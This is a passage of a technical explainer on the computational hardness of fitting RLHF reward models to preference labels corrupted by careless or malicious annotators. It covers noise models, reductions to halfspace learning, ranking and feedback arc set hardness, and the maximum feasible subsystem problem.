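# The computational complexity of fitting reward models to corrupted preference labels

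## Reward models, wrong labels and what "hard" means

A reward model is a function that scores responses, such as a chatbot's answers to a question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, then train a language model to produce text that scores well. Some of the comparison labels are wrong because annotators misread, get tired, have biases or, less often, set out to do damage. The computational complexity of fitting a reward model is how much computing time it takes to find a good one despite the wrong labels.

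The simplest reward models are easy to fit when every label is correct. Daniely (2016), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, notes that linear programming, a standard and fast method, then finds a perfect fit. A small fraction of wrong labels can make fitting hard, and how hard depends on how the errors arose and what counts as a good fit.

### A preference pair and a linear reward

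In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and recommends checking a current source. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up one preference pair. The choice is its preference label y, which is +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. Here y is −1 because the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which is the second.

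A feature map φ turns a prompt x and a response a into a list of d numbers, φ(x, a). The numbers usually come from inside a language model, often from its final hidden state, which is the last list of numbers the network computes before predicting the next word. That list has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues.

A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·φ(x, a). To compare a with another response b, only the difference vector z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) matters, because the gap between the two scores is w·z. If w·z is positive, the reward model puts a first. Each label therefore makes one demand on the weights, that w·z have the same sign as y, and this turns reward fitting into the old problem of separating points with a plane. (Adding the same constant to every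 score changes no comparison, so pairwise data can never fix the overall level of the reward.)

To build a deployed reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. Theorists instead mostly freeze φ and study only w. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) assumes a known, fixed feature map. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) suggests getting this map by removing the last layer of a pretrained model and using w as the weights of the layer that replaces it.

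### Two measures of fit

The usual way to choose w assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In this model, the annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(w·z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. The weights that make the observed labels most probable minimise the logistic loss, which is the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·z)) over all pairs. This loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in w, so an algorithm that keeps stepping downhill reaches the minimum.

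The disagreement rate, which learning theorists call the 0-1 error, is the fraction of labeled pairs that the reward model orders opposite to the label. It can rank two reward models in the opposite order from the logistic loss. Suppose that on a hundred pairs, reward model A gets one pair wrong by a gap of 10, while reward model B gets ten pairs wrong by a gap of 0.1 each. These mistakes add about 10 to A's total logistic loss and about 7.4 to B's, so B looks better on the misordered pairs. But A's disagreement rate is much lower, at 1% against 10%. The disagreement rate also gives an algorithm no slope to follow, because a small change in w usually flips no pairs, and when a pair does flip, the rate jumps.

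OPT is the lowest disagreement rate that any reward model in the chosen class can reach. Under Bradley-Terry, OPT is above zero even when annotators are honest, because they may prefer either response when the two are nearly tied.

### Who makes the mistakes

Suppose there is a true linear reward whose ordering the labels would follow if there were no errors. Noise models describe how the recorded labels depart from that ordering. The table lists these models from mildest to harshest.

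| Noise model | Rule | An annotator who fits it | Careless or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Every label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half | Someone who hits the wrong button one time in twenty, whatever the pair | Careless |
| Massart noise | Each pair has its own unknown flip probability, never above a bound η below one half | Someone who seldom errs on short answers but misjudges three in ten long medical ones | Careless |
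| Adversarial flips | An adversary sees the data and flips any labels, up to a fraction η | A saboteur who marks hate speech as the better response | Malicious |
| Replacement of whole pairs | An adversary swaps up to a fraction η of the pairs for invented ones, responses and label together | A contractor who also supplies the responses and slips in fabricated comparisons | Malicious |

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) warns that malicious annotators could deliberately give wrong labels on content-moderation projects. It also mentions that an untrained annotator might reward a household robot for finishing quickly and overlook the property damage it caused.

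Under Massart noise, the bound η can be much larger than the optimum OPT. If long medical answers make up 5% of the pairs and the annotator gets 30% of those and 2% of the rest wrong, the true reward disagrees with 3.4% of all labels, yet η is 30%. A guarantee of error near η is therefore weak here. Bradley-Terry labels satisfy the Massart condition only if the score gaps are bounded away from zero. If every gap is at least 1, the flip probability is at most 27%, but it is exactly one half when two responses have equal scores.

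The last column of the table is a rough guide, with exceptions in both directions. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) recalls an observation from the 1980s that Massart noise is equivalent to an adversary who controls a randomly chosen share η of the labels. So a saboteur who receives a random tenth of the pairs and chooses which of them to mislabel produces nothing worse than Massart noise with η = 0.1. An annotator who means no harm can do more damage, as with one of the annotators simulated by Bukharin and colleagues, who is short-sighted and judges clips of robot movement mainly by how they end. When a strong finish hides a poor start, this annotator's flip probability is 1, so no Massart bound holds and the errors belong with adversarial flips.

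Agnostic learning covers such cases by assuming nothing about where the labels came from. For any given ε, the learner must find a hypothesis with error at most OPT + ε, in time that grows moderately with d and 1/ε. Theorists also study a weaker goal, which is error within some factor of OPT.

An adversary who only flips labels cannot change the responses, but one who replaces whole examples can. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of replacement. Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace, while under nasty noise the adversary reads the whole dataset first and then chooses. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an attacker inspect N preference pairs and rewrite the features and labels of up to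 εN of them. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but the rule matches what learning theorists call nasty noise or, in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), bounded contamination.

### Too little information or too little time

A learner can fail for a statistical reason, which is that the data do not contain the answer. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is to learn how tastes are correlated, such as whether people who like one response tend to like another. If all responses are equally popular on average, every head-to-head comparison comes out fifty-fifty whatever the correlations are, so two populations with quite different tastes generate identical data. A faster computer does not help, but asking people to pick the best of three responses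 does. Noise also sets statistical limits. Blanc and colleagues recall in their work on nasty noise that, for nearly every function class of interest, an adversary who replaces a fraction η of the examples can force an error of about 2η on any deterministic prediction rule.

With a computational limit, by contrast, the data contain the answer but no fast algorithm finds it. Counting candidate models shows how this can happen with linear rewards. If there are 100 features and each weight is rounded to one of 256 levels, there are 256^100 = 2^800 candidate reward models. In this example, the best candidate disagrees with 5% of labels in the long run, and a candidate is bad if it disagrees with 25% or more. The learner collects 5,000 independent labelled pairs and keeps the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

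A bad candidate can win only if it disagrees with 6% or less of the 5,000 labels or the best candidate disagrees with more than 6%. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for repeated coin tosses, the chance that a given bad candidate does this well is at most e^(−633). There are at most 2^800 bad candidates, or about e^555, so the chance that any of them does is below e^(−78). The best candidate stays under 6% with probability above 99%. Five thousand labels are therefore almost certainly enough to pick out a reward model with a disagreement rate below 25%. The same crude count requires about 55,000 labels to get below 10%.

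The count doesn't depend on why the labels are wrong. Blanc and colleagues make this point generally for malicious and nasty noise, where a brute-force search for the function that agrees with the most examples gets within a constant factor of the best possible error. But the search has more than 10^240 candidates to try, and nobody knows a shortcut that is fast on every dataset when the flips are adversarial. Fast algorithms took a long time to find even for mild noise. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that the number of examples needed under Massart noise is well understood, but that until 2019 no known fast algorithm guaranteed an error of even 49%, slightly better than guessing, at a noise bound of 1%.

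### What counts as evidence that a problem is hard

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. With d = 100 features, d³ is a million steps, while 2^d is about 10^30. Even an algorithm that takes d^20 steps counts as efficient, so a problem's failure to meet this standard is strong evidence that it is hard.

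The difficulty also depends on what the algorithm may output. A proper learner has to return a member of the class it competes with, in this case a weight vector w. An improper learner may return any classifier that can be evaluated quickly, such as a neural network that takes in a pair and predicts the label. Improper learning can be much easier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) mentions halfspaces whose weights must all be 0 or 1. Even with clean labels, finding one that fits is intractable under standard assumptions, but the problem becomes tractable if the learner may use arbitrary weights.

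**NP-hardness.** NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. "Does some w agree with at least 950 of these 1,000 labels?" is in NP because, given w, one can count the labels it agrees with. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). If they are right, an NP-hardness proof rules out any algorithm that is both fast and correct on every input. An algorithm may still be fast on the inputs people have in practice, because the proof needs only a few contrived inputs.

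Daniely reports that the known NP-hardness results for noisy halfspaces apply only to proper learners. Blanc, Koch and colleagues describe a theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that explains why. Proving by certain standard methods that improper learning is NP-hard would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP that theorists expect to be infinite. In their own paper, Blanc, Koch and colleagues get around this barrier by restricting how many examples the learner sees. But their result does not carry over to linear rewards, because it concerns a class of functions they built from satisfiability problems, and that class becomes easy to learn once examples are plentiful.

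**Cryptographic hardness.** To cover improper learners, theorists start from a problem they believe to be hard on random inputs, such as Learning With Errors (LWE). The input is a set of random vectors, each paired with a number. The task is to tell whether the numbers are random or are the vectors' inner products with a fixed secret, modulo q and with a little noise. Cryptographers build encryption on the belief that nobody can do this fast. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert LWE samples into labelled points. If there is a secret, the points follow a halfspace with Massart noise, and if there is none, the labels are almost independent of the points. Anyone with a good enough fast learner could therefore train it on converted samples and test its predictions on fresh ones, and success would show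 that there is a secret. The test uses only the learner's predictions, so the result covers learners that output any form of hypothesis.

If LWE is as hard as cryptographers think, such a proof rules out every polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, that works for all data distributions. Fast learning may still be possible on distributions that look nothing like converted LWE samples. Whether real difference vectors resemble those samples is a separate question. Daniely's theorem has the same structure but rests on a different assumption, about random systems of parity constraints.

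**Statistical query lower bounds.** A statistical query (SQ) algorithm uses only averages over the data, such as the average of y times the seventh entry of z, each accurate to within a tolerance τ. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows that about 1/τ² examples are enough to answer one query, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 labels. The SQ model covers gradient descent and moment methods, as *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes. Reward models are usually fitted by gradient steps on the logistic loss, which also fits the SQ model because each gradient is an average over pairs.

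An SQ lower bound rules out, without unproven assumptions, every SQ algorithm that makes few queries at moderate tolerance, but it does not rule out algorithms that work on individual examples. The classic case is parity functions, which test whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains that they are hard for SQ algorithms, while Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, learns them from clean examples. Lattice basis reduction, a technique from number theory, beats an SQ lower bound in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023).

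Neither exception is likely to help much with preference data. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) states that the existing lattice algorithms for statistical problems need nearly noiseless observations, and that a little noise makes one of the problems the paper solves hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

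## How fitting preferences becomes a halfspace problem

For decades, theorists have studied the problem of separating labelled points with a plane, and they have proved much of it hard when some labels are wrong. To carry those proofs over to reward models, one must show that every hard set of labelled points can also occur as a set of comparisons, which requires an assumption about the features.

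### From comparisons to halfspaces

The demand that each label makes on the weights, that w·z have the same sign as y, can be written as y(w·z) > 0. If w·z = 0, the reward model makes no choice. Counting that as a mistake, the disagreement rate is

err(w) = Pr[ y(w·z) ≤ 0 ].

A homogeneous halfspace is a classifier that labels a point z by the sign of w·z, which tells us which side of a plane through the origin z lies on. If we treat each difference vector as a point z and each preference label as its class y, the halfspace's error equals the reward model's disagreement rate. The reward model with the lowest disagreement rate is therefore the homogeneous halfspace with the lowest error. The translation also works for clips of robot behaviour, where a clip's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps. With a linear reward, z is then the difference between the two clips' summed features.

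*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this equivalence to show that error-free comparisons are easy to learn from. With m features, a number of comparisons proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε is enough to correctly predict all but a fraction ε of new comparisons, with probability 1 − δ.

Ge and colleagues measure error against what the annotator truly prefers, while the disagreement rate measures it against the recorded label. When labels are noisy, the two measures can differ greatly. Ge and colleagues consider a data source that repeatedly shows a single, nearly tied pair. Bradley-Terry labels for that pair are close to coin flips, and in their proof the number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows exponentially in 1/ε. The same data pose no difficulty under the disagreement rate, because every reward model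 disagrees with about half the labels and so none is far from OPT.

Labels can conflict because someone made a mistake or because people have different tastes, and the computational problem is the same either way. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each annotator a separate weight vector, so two honest people can label the same pair in opposite ways, and no single w agrees with both. The paper adapts a rule from voting theory called pairwise majority consistency, which says that if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward should rank the responses the same way. When such a reward exists, it is easy to compute. Once the labels on each pair are replaced by the majority's choice, linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities at once. Even so, according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026),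 a reward model can score b above a when most people chose a. The difficult case is when the majority choices themselves conflict.

### Five comparisons, one of them wrong

Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and clarity, and the annotator values them equally, so the true weights are (1, 1). The annotator compares five pairs and hits the wrong button on the fifth. The table lists the inequality that each label imposes on w = (a, b) and the value of y(w·z) for four choices of w. The inequality holds when this value is positive.

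| Pair | z | Label y | Inequality | w = (1, 1) | w = (1, 0) | w = (1, −1) | w = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | +1 | 2a − b > 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | +1 | −a + 3b > 0 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −1 | 3a − b > 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | −1 | −a + 2b > 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 2) | −1 (should be +1) | −a − 2b > 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inequalities satisfied | | | | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

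No w satisfies all five inequalities. Pairs 1 and 4 force a and b to be positive, and pair 5 then fails. Another way to prove this is to add 4 times the first inequality, 5 times the fourth and 3 times the fifth. All the terms cancel, which leaves 0 > 0. By Gordan's theorem, some combination like this exists whenever a list of inequalities of this kind has no solution, so there is always a short proof when a perfect fit is impossible. Nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every dataset to show that no reward model can satisfy more than, say, 80% of the labels.

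The true weights satisfy four of the five pairs, which is the best possible score, so OPT is 20%. The wrong label also stands out, because any w that satisfies pair 5 fails at least two of the others. If the annotator had labelled only pairs 1, 4 and 5, any two of the three inequalities could hold together, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which label was wrong.

The weights (1, 0) satisfy two of the inequalities, and their negative, (−1, 0), satisfies the other three. Unless w·z is zero, each inequality holds for exactly one of w and −w, so one of the two gets at least half the labels right on any dataset. A theorem that no fast algorithm can beat 50% therefore means no fast algorithm can do anything useful on the worst data.

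With two features, finding the best w is simple. As w turns through a full circle, the number of satisfied inequalities changes only when w becomes perpendicular to one of the difference vectors. Five difference vectors divide the circle into ten arcs, and testing one w from each arc finds the best. The same method works in any fixed number of dimensions, but the number of regions grows rapidly as features are added. For 5,000 comparisons and 100 features, it can exceed 10^200. The hardness theorems apply when the number of features grows with the data.

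### From halfspaces back to comparisons

Proving that reward fitting is hard requires the reverse reduction, which turns a classification problem already known to be hard into a set of comparisons. In the classification problem, we are given points x with labels y and must find weights u and a threshold t such that the sign of u·x − t matches as many labels as possible. The threshold means that the separating plane need not pass through the origin, whereas the plane w·z = 0 always does.

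A fixed baseline response gets around this. For each point x, create a response whose features are (x, 1), meaning the coordinates of x followed by a 1. Compare it with a baseline whose features are all zero, written (0, 0), and record y as the preference label. The difference vector is z = (x, 1). If the reward has weights w = (u, −t), then

w·z = u·x − t.

Each reward therefore corresponds to exactly one halfspace, threshold included, and the two make mistakes on the same examples.

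For instance, suppose the points 1 and 2 on a line are labeled −1, and the points 4 and 5 are labeled +1. A threshold of 3 separates the two groups, but no homogeneous halfspace does, because all four points lie on the same side of zero. As comparisons against the baseline, the points become the difference vectors (1, 1), (2, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 1). The reward weights (1, −3) give them score gaps of −2, −1, 1 and 2, whose signs match all four labels.

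The conversion takes almost no time and adds only one feature. It preserves the number of mistakes, so OPT and any guarantee of coming within some factor of OPT also stay the same. The labels don't change either, so Massart noise with bound η remains Massart noise with the same bound. The argument also covers improper learners, such as a neural network that predicts which of two responses the annotator prefers. One can classify a point x by giving the network (x, 1) and the baseline.

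A fast algorithm for fitting linear rewards would therefore also learn halfspaces quickly. Hardness theorems for halfspaces, including those about satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible, carry over to reward models. The conversion adds a coordinate, which changes the length and distribution of the vectors, so results that depend on a margin or on Gaussian features need a separate check.

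The construction assumes that the feature map can produce every vector used in the hard problem. For each point x in that problem, some response must have the features (x, 1), where the last feature is 1 for ordinary responses and 0 for the baseline. This last feature could record whether the reply differs from a standard refusal. The baseline can also have nonzero features b, as long as the other responses have the features b + (x, 1).

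Researchers can legitimately collect preferences by comparing every response with a baseline. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the two responses in a pair need not come from the same distribution. One might come from a base model and the other from a policy the researcher controls.

The assumption that features can be arbitrary vectors is harder to defend, because a real feature map is a particular trained network that can produce only some vectors. The hardness theorems apply to algorithms guaranteed to work for every feature map, and the problem may be much easier for a particular network's features.

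Restricting feature vectors to a fixed length, though, doesn't by itself make the problem easier. Many language models rescale the final hidden state to a roughly fixed length, which seems to rule out an all-zero baseline. But suppose all feature vectors lie on a sphere and the baseline is a point b on it. A line from b in any direction v meets the sphere at one other point, unless it only touches the sphere at b. A response with its features at that other point differs from the baseline by a multiple of v. The size of the multiple doesn't affect the sign of the score gap, and if the multiple is negative, one can swap the two responses. Nearly every direction is therefore still available. To make the problem easier, a restriction has to limit which directions occur or how often they occur.

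### When both responses come from the same model

Developers often draw both responses from one model, so neither is a designated baseline. If the features include a coordinate that is 1 for every response, it cancels in the difference vector, which leaves the halfspace without a threshold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes no comparison, since both responses answer the same prompt. With a linear reward, the prompt can therefore affect comparisons only through features that combine it with the response. One of their examples is conciseness, which readers value more in a summary than in creative writing.

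This leaves homogeneous halfspaces, unless annotators favor a response for its position. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that people may systematically value the response on the left more highly. If being on the left adds c to a response's value, the annotator prefers the left response when w·z + c > 0, so the halfspace again has a threshold.

Drawing both responses from one model also makes the difference vectors z and −z equally likely, because chance decides which response comes first. A hard classification problem need not have this symmetry, but we can add it by swapping the two responses in each example with probability 1/2, which replaces (z, y) by (−z, −y). Both signs change, so y(w·z) stays the same. Every homogeneous halfspace therefore makes the same mistakes as before, and OPT is unchanged. The swap also preserves any Massart bound, but not the error of a halfspace with a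 threshold t, because y(w·z − t) becomes y(w·z + t).

Suppose a fast learner works on all such symmetric data and returns a predictor h with error e. Let h′ be the predictor that swaps the responses, applies h, and reverses the answer. On the original data, the errors of h and h′ average to e, so at least one of them has error e or less, and testing both on fresh examples shows which. A fast learner for symmetric data would therefore give a fast learner for the original data, so hardness for homogeneous halfspaces carries over to symmetric distributions, for both proper and improper learners.

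Ordinary sampling from one model can produce these symmetric problems. Suppose each prompt has two possible replies, with features z/2 and −z/2, and the model gives each half the time. If we draw two replies independently and discard identical pairs, the difference vector of each remaining pair is z or −z with equal probability, as the swapping argument requires.

Daniely's hard examples still apply under this restriction because his halfspaces have no threshold. His points have coordinates of ±1, and he builds them from parity constraints, each on K of n variables. He encodes each constraint as a list of simple indicators, then adds products of up to about ½√K·log K of those indicators as further coordinates. A linear function of the coordinates can then compute a polynomial that behaves like parity on most of the constraints. A feature map would need a great many such products to reproduce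 his examples exactly.

A stricter version of the restriction requires all responses to be independent draws from a single distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Daniely's points can't arise as difference vectors under this version, because two independent draws will sometimes be close together and so can't always differ by exactly 1 in every coordinate.

A common refusal again solves the problem. If a model gives the same refusal nine times in ten and we discard pairs of identical refusals, about 95% of the remaining pairs compare a refusal with a real answer. These work like comparisons against a baseline. We label the other 5% by coin flips. A reward model that made no mistakes on the baseline comparisons now disagrees with about 2.6% of all the labels, and one that was right half the time is still right half the time. The problem therefore remains hard, but OPT can be close to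 zero only if refusals are even more common.

Worst-case examples are known to carry over unless they need a threshold and the distribution of the features is fixed in advance. The main case of a fixed distribution is Gaussian features. Appending a 1 to the feature vector x removes the threshold, but (x, 1) isn't Gaussian, so a theorem about Gaussian data doesn't apply. Huang and Juba (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* why the earlier cryptographic proofs depended on thresholds. Those proofs use two parallel planes with a narrow band between them, and the advantage over random guessing is roughly the probability that a point falls in the band. At least one of the planes has to miss the origin, and therefore needs a threshold, because two parallel planes through the origin would coincide.

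Assuming that LWE is hard, Huang and Juba use a different argument to prove hardness for homogeneous halfspaces with Gaussian features. Their setting fits preference data well because the difference between two independent Gaussian feature vectors is also Gaussian. Other hardness results that combine thresholds with restricted features would need a similar change to apply to pairs drawn from one model.

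### One free score per response

Instead of using shared features, a reward model can give each response its own independent score. This reward is still linear, because we can use n features for n responses and give response a a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. The weight s_a is then the score of response a, and the model fits a label that prefers a to b when s_a > s_b. Only the order of the scores matters, so fitting the reward means choosing a ranking.

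In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) describe preference data as a directed graph, with a point for each clip of behaviour and an arrow for each label. Their method for training aircraft-handling agents first gives each clip a free score of this kind, fitted with the logistic loss, and then explains the scores with a small tree of readable rules. In one version, each step adds the rule that removes the most disagreements. This greedy search doesn't guarantee the best tree.

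If the arrows contain no cycle, topological sorting quickly finds a ranking that agrees with every label. If the labels instead put A above B, B above C, and C above A, any ranking must violate at least one of them. The three difference vectors add up to zero, the same kind of contradiction as in the five-comparison example. Finding the ranking that violates the fewest arrows is called the minimum feedback arc set problem, usually stated as deleting the fewest arrows from a graph so that no cycle remains.

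*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) proves that it is NP-hard to find scores that minimise the number of pairwise errors. Since algorithms can minimise convex losses efficiently, the paper concludes that no convex loss can lead to the best scores in every case unless P = NP.

The difficulty of the problem depends on which pairs people have compared. Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues report in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* that the exact problem is NP-hard on general graphs, even if no response appears in more than three comparisons. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007) report in *How to Rank with Few Errors* that it is also NP-hard to get within a factor of about 1.36 of the fewest possible violations. The best guarantee they list for a fast algorithm is a factor that grows like log n · log log n. If the goal is instead to maximize the number of satisfied labels, *On the NP-Hardness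 of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2013) shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 14/15 of the largest possible number.

Guruswami and colleagues prove a much stronger result, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about networks in which each point must be given a colour and each link specifies which colour at one end goes with each colour at the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which nearly all links can be satisfied from networks in which almost none can. Theorists are less sure of it than of P ≠ NP.

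If the conjecture is true, then even when some ranking agrees with 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find one that agrees with 51%. The same holds for any fixed percentages closer to 100 and 50. A random ranking agrees with half the labels on average, so in the worst case no fast algorithm does noticeably better than chance. Also, no fast algorithm can always find a ranking whose number of violated labels is within a constant factor of the minimum.

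Much of this difficulty does not arise with ordinary chatbot data. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the graph splits into one small piece per prompt. Nine answers have 362,880 possible rankings, few enough for a computer to try them all. But free scores fitted this way do not give a score to a new answer. A reward model generalises through shared features, which also link the prompts and make the problem hard again. Free scores can be hard to fit when the graph is large and connected. Bewley and colleagues' procedure builds such a graph by asking a person to compare each new clip with randomly chosen earlier ones.

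The difficulty also depends on where the conflicts come from. *Learning to Order Things* (2011) studies preferences that combine several raters, each of whom sorts the items into grades. If the raters use three or more grades, finding the ranking that best agrees with the combined preferences is NP-complete. With two grades, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, it takes linear time. A rater's preference between two items is then the difference between the items' grades, so the best ranking comes from adding up each item's grades, weighted by rater, and sorting by the totals.

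The problem also becomes easier to approximate if people have compared every pair of responses, which makes the comparison graph a tournament. Finding the best ranking exactly is still NP-hard, but *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* proves that sorting the responses by how often they won produces at most five times the minimum number of violations, and that this factor cannot be improved for that method.

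Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a polynomial-time approximation scheme for tournaments. For any fixed λ > 0, their randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a ranking whose expected number of violations is at most (1 + λ) times the minimum.

The algorithm starts from a ranking that is already within a constant factor of the best, and moves single responses to new positions for as long as that reduces the violations. It then splits the ranking in two at a random place, handles each part separately, and compares the result with a ranking of the whole group produced by sampling. The error from sampling is a tiny fraction of all pairs, which is acceptable if even the best ranking violates many labels. If the best ranking violates few, the improved ranking must already be close to it, and splitting adds few violations.

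The running time grows as the sixth power of the number of responses. It also grows doubly exponentially as λ shrinks, which makes high accuracy impractical. The same algorithm works for Kemeny-Young rank aggregation, where several people each rank all the responses and the goal is to find the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with theirs. This problem is NP-hard with as few as four people.

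The guarantee requires some information about every pair, which for 1,000 responses means 499,500 comparisons. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) builds on the algorithms for tournaments and reduces the number of comparisons to nearly optimal by selecting which pairs to label. The labels may be inconsistent, but the algorithm must be able to get a label for any pair it selects, which is not possible when a developer has only a fixed dataset.

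## Satisfying as many preferences as possible: the maximum feasible subsystem problem

If annotators follow a linear reward and make no mistakes, linear programming finds a reward that fits all their labels. Fitting a label means satisfying y(w·z) > 0, but linear-programming solvers require non-strict inequalities. Multiplying w by a positive constant scales every score gap and changes no comparison, so if some w satisfies all the strict inequalities, a large enough multiple of it satisfies y(w·z) ≥ 1 for every pair. A solver finds such a w in polynomial time. In the five-comparison example, once pair 5 has its correct label, the true weights (1, 1) give the values 1, 2, 2, 1 and 3, so they satisfy y(w·z) ≥ 1 without rescaling.

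The reward the solver returns fits the labels but may have more nonzero weights than necessary. *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a solution whose number of nonzero weights is within a constant factor of the minimum, even when the labels contain no errors.

A wrong label often leaves the linear program without a solution. The developer then knows that the labels conflict, but not which ones to discard. Choosing them is the maximum feasible subsystem problem, in which the goal is to satisfy as many linear relations as possible from a set that cannot all hold.

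Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, study the minimal conflicts in such a system, which are sets of inequalities that cannot all hold but become consistent if any one is dropped. The five comparisons contain four minimal conflicts: pairs 1, 2 and 5; pairs 1, 4 and 5; pairs 2, 3 and 5; and pairs 3, 4 and 5. Pair 5 belongs to all of them, so dropping it alone makes the remaining comparisons consistent. In general, making a dataset consistent requires dropping at least one label from every minimal conflict. With d features, a minimal conflict contains at most d + 1 labels, but the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

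### The densest hemisphere

Johnson and Preparata, in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, ask which hemisphere of a sphere contains the most points from a given set. Their question came from political science, where each point stands for one voter's preferences on d issues and the axis of the best hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to support.

Fitting a reward to as many preference labels as possible is the same problem as finding the hemisphere that contains the most vectors. Multiplying each difference vector z by its label y reverses the vector if the annotator chose the second response. A reward w then satisfies a label exactly when yz lies in the hemisphere centred on w. Johnson and Preparata treat both open hemispheres, which leave out the boundary, and closed ones, which include it. Closed hemispheres count ties as successes, so they have to exclude w = 0, which scores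 every response equally and would satisfy every label.

They prove both versions NP-complete when the number of dimensions can grow. Their proof starts from MAX 2-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₃". The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that as many clauses as possible hold. In the hemisphere version, each variable has a weight of +1 for true or −1 for false, and one extra feature has a weight of 1.5. The clause "x₁ or x₂" becomes a vector with a 4 for each of its two variables and a 1 for the extra feature. A "not" changes the 4 to −4. The score gap is 9.5 if both parts of the clause are true, 1.5 if one is, and −6.5 if neither is, so the inequality holds exactly when the clause does.

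So far, a learner could still choose other weights, such as 0 for a variable. Johnson and Preparata therefore add many vectors so that such choices satisfy fewer inequalities. Some of these vectors have 4 or −4 for one variable and −2 for the extra feature. With the intended weights, one vector of each opposite pair has a gap of 1 and the other a gap of −7. If the variable's weight is close to 0, both gaps are negative. Each of these vectors comes in many slightly different copies, so a learner who departs from the intended weights loses more inequalities than it could gain from all the clauses together. The vectors contain only the numbers −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4, so the problem is hard even when features are limited to these six values.

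According to *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems*, Amaldi and Kann extended the result to other kinds of linear relation, showing that the problem is NP-hard for equations, strict inequalities and non-strict inequalities. In preference data, a strict inequality represents a choice between two responses, and an equation w·z = 0 would represent a judgement that they are equally good. The problem remains hard for homogeneous systems whose coefficients are all +1 or −1, so the two responses in each pair differ by exactly one unit on every feature.

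### Counting successes or counting mistakes

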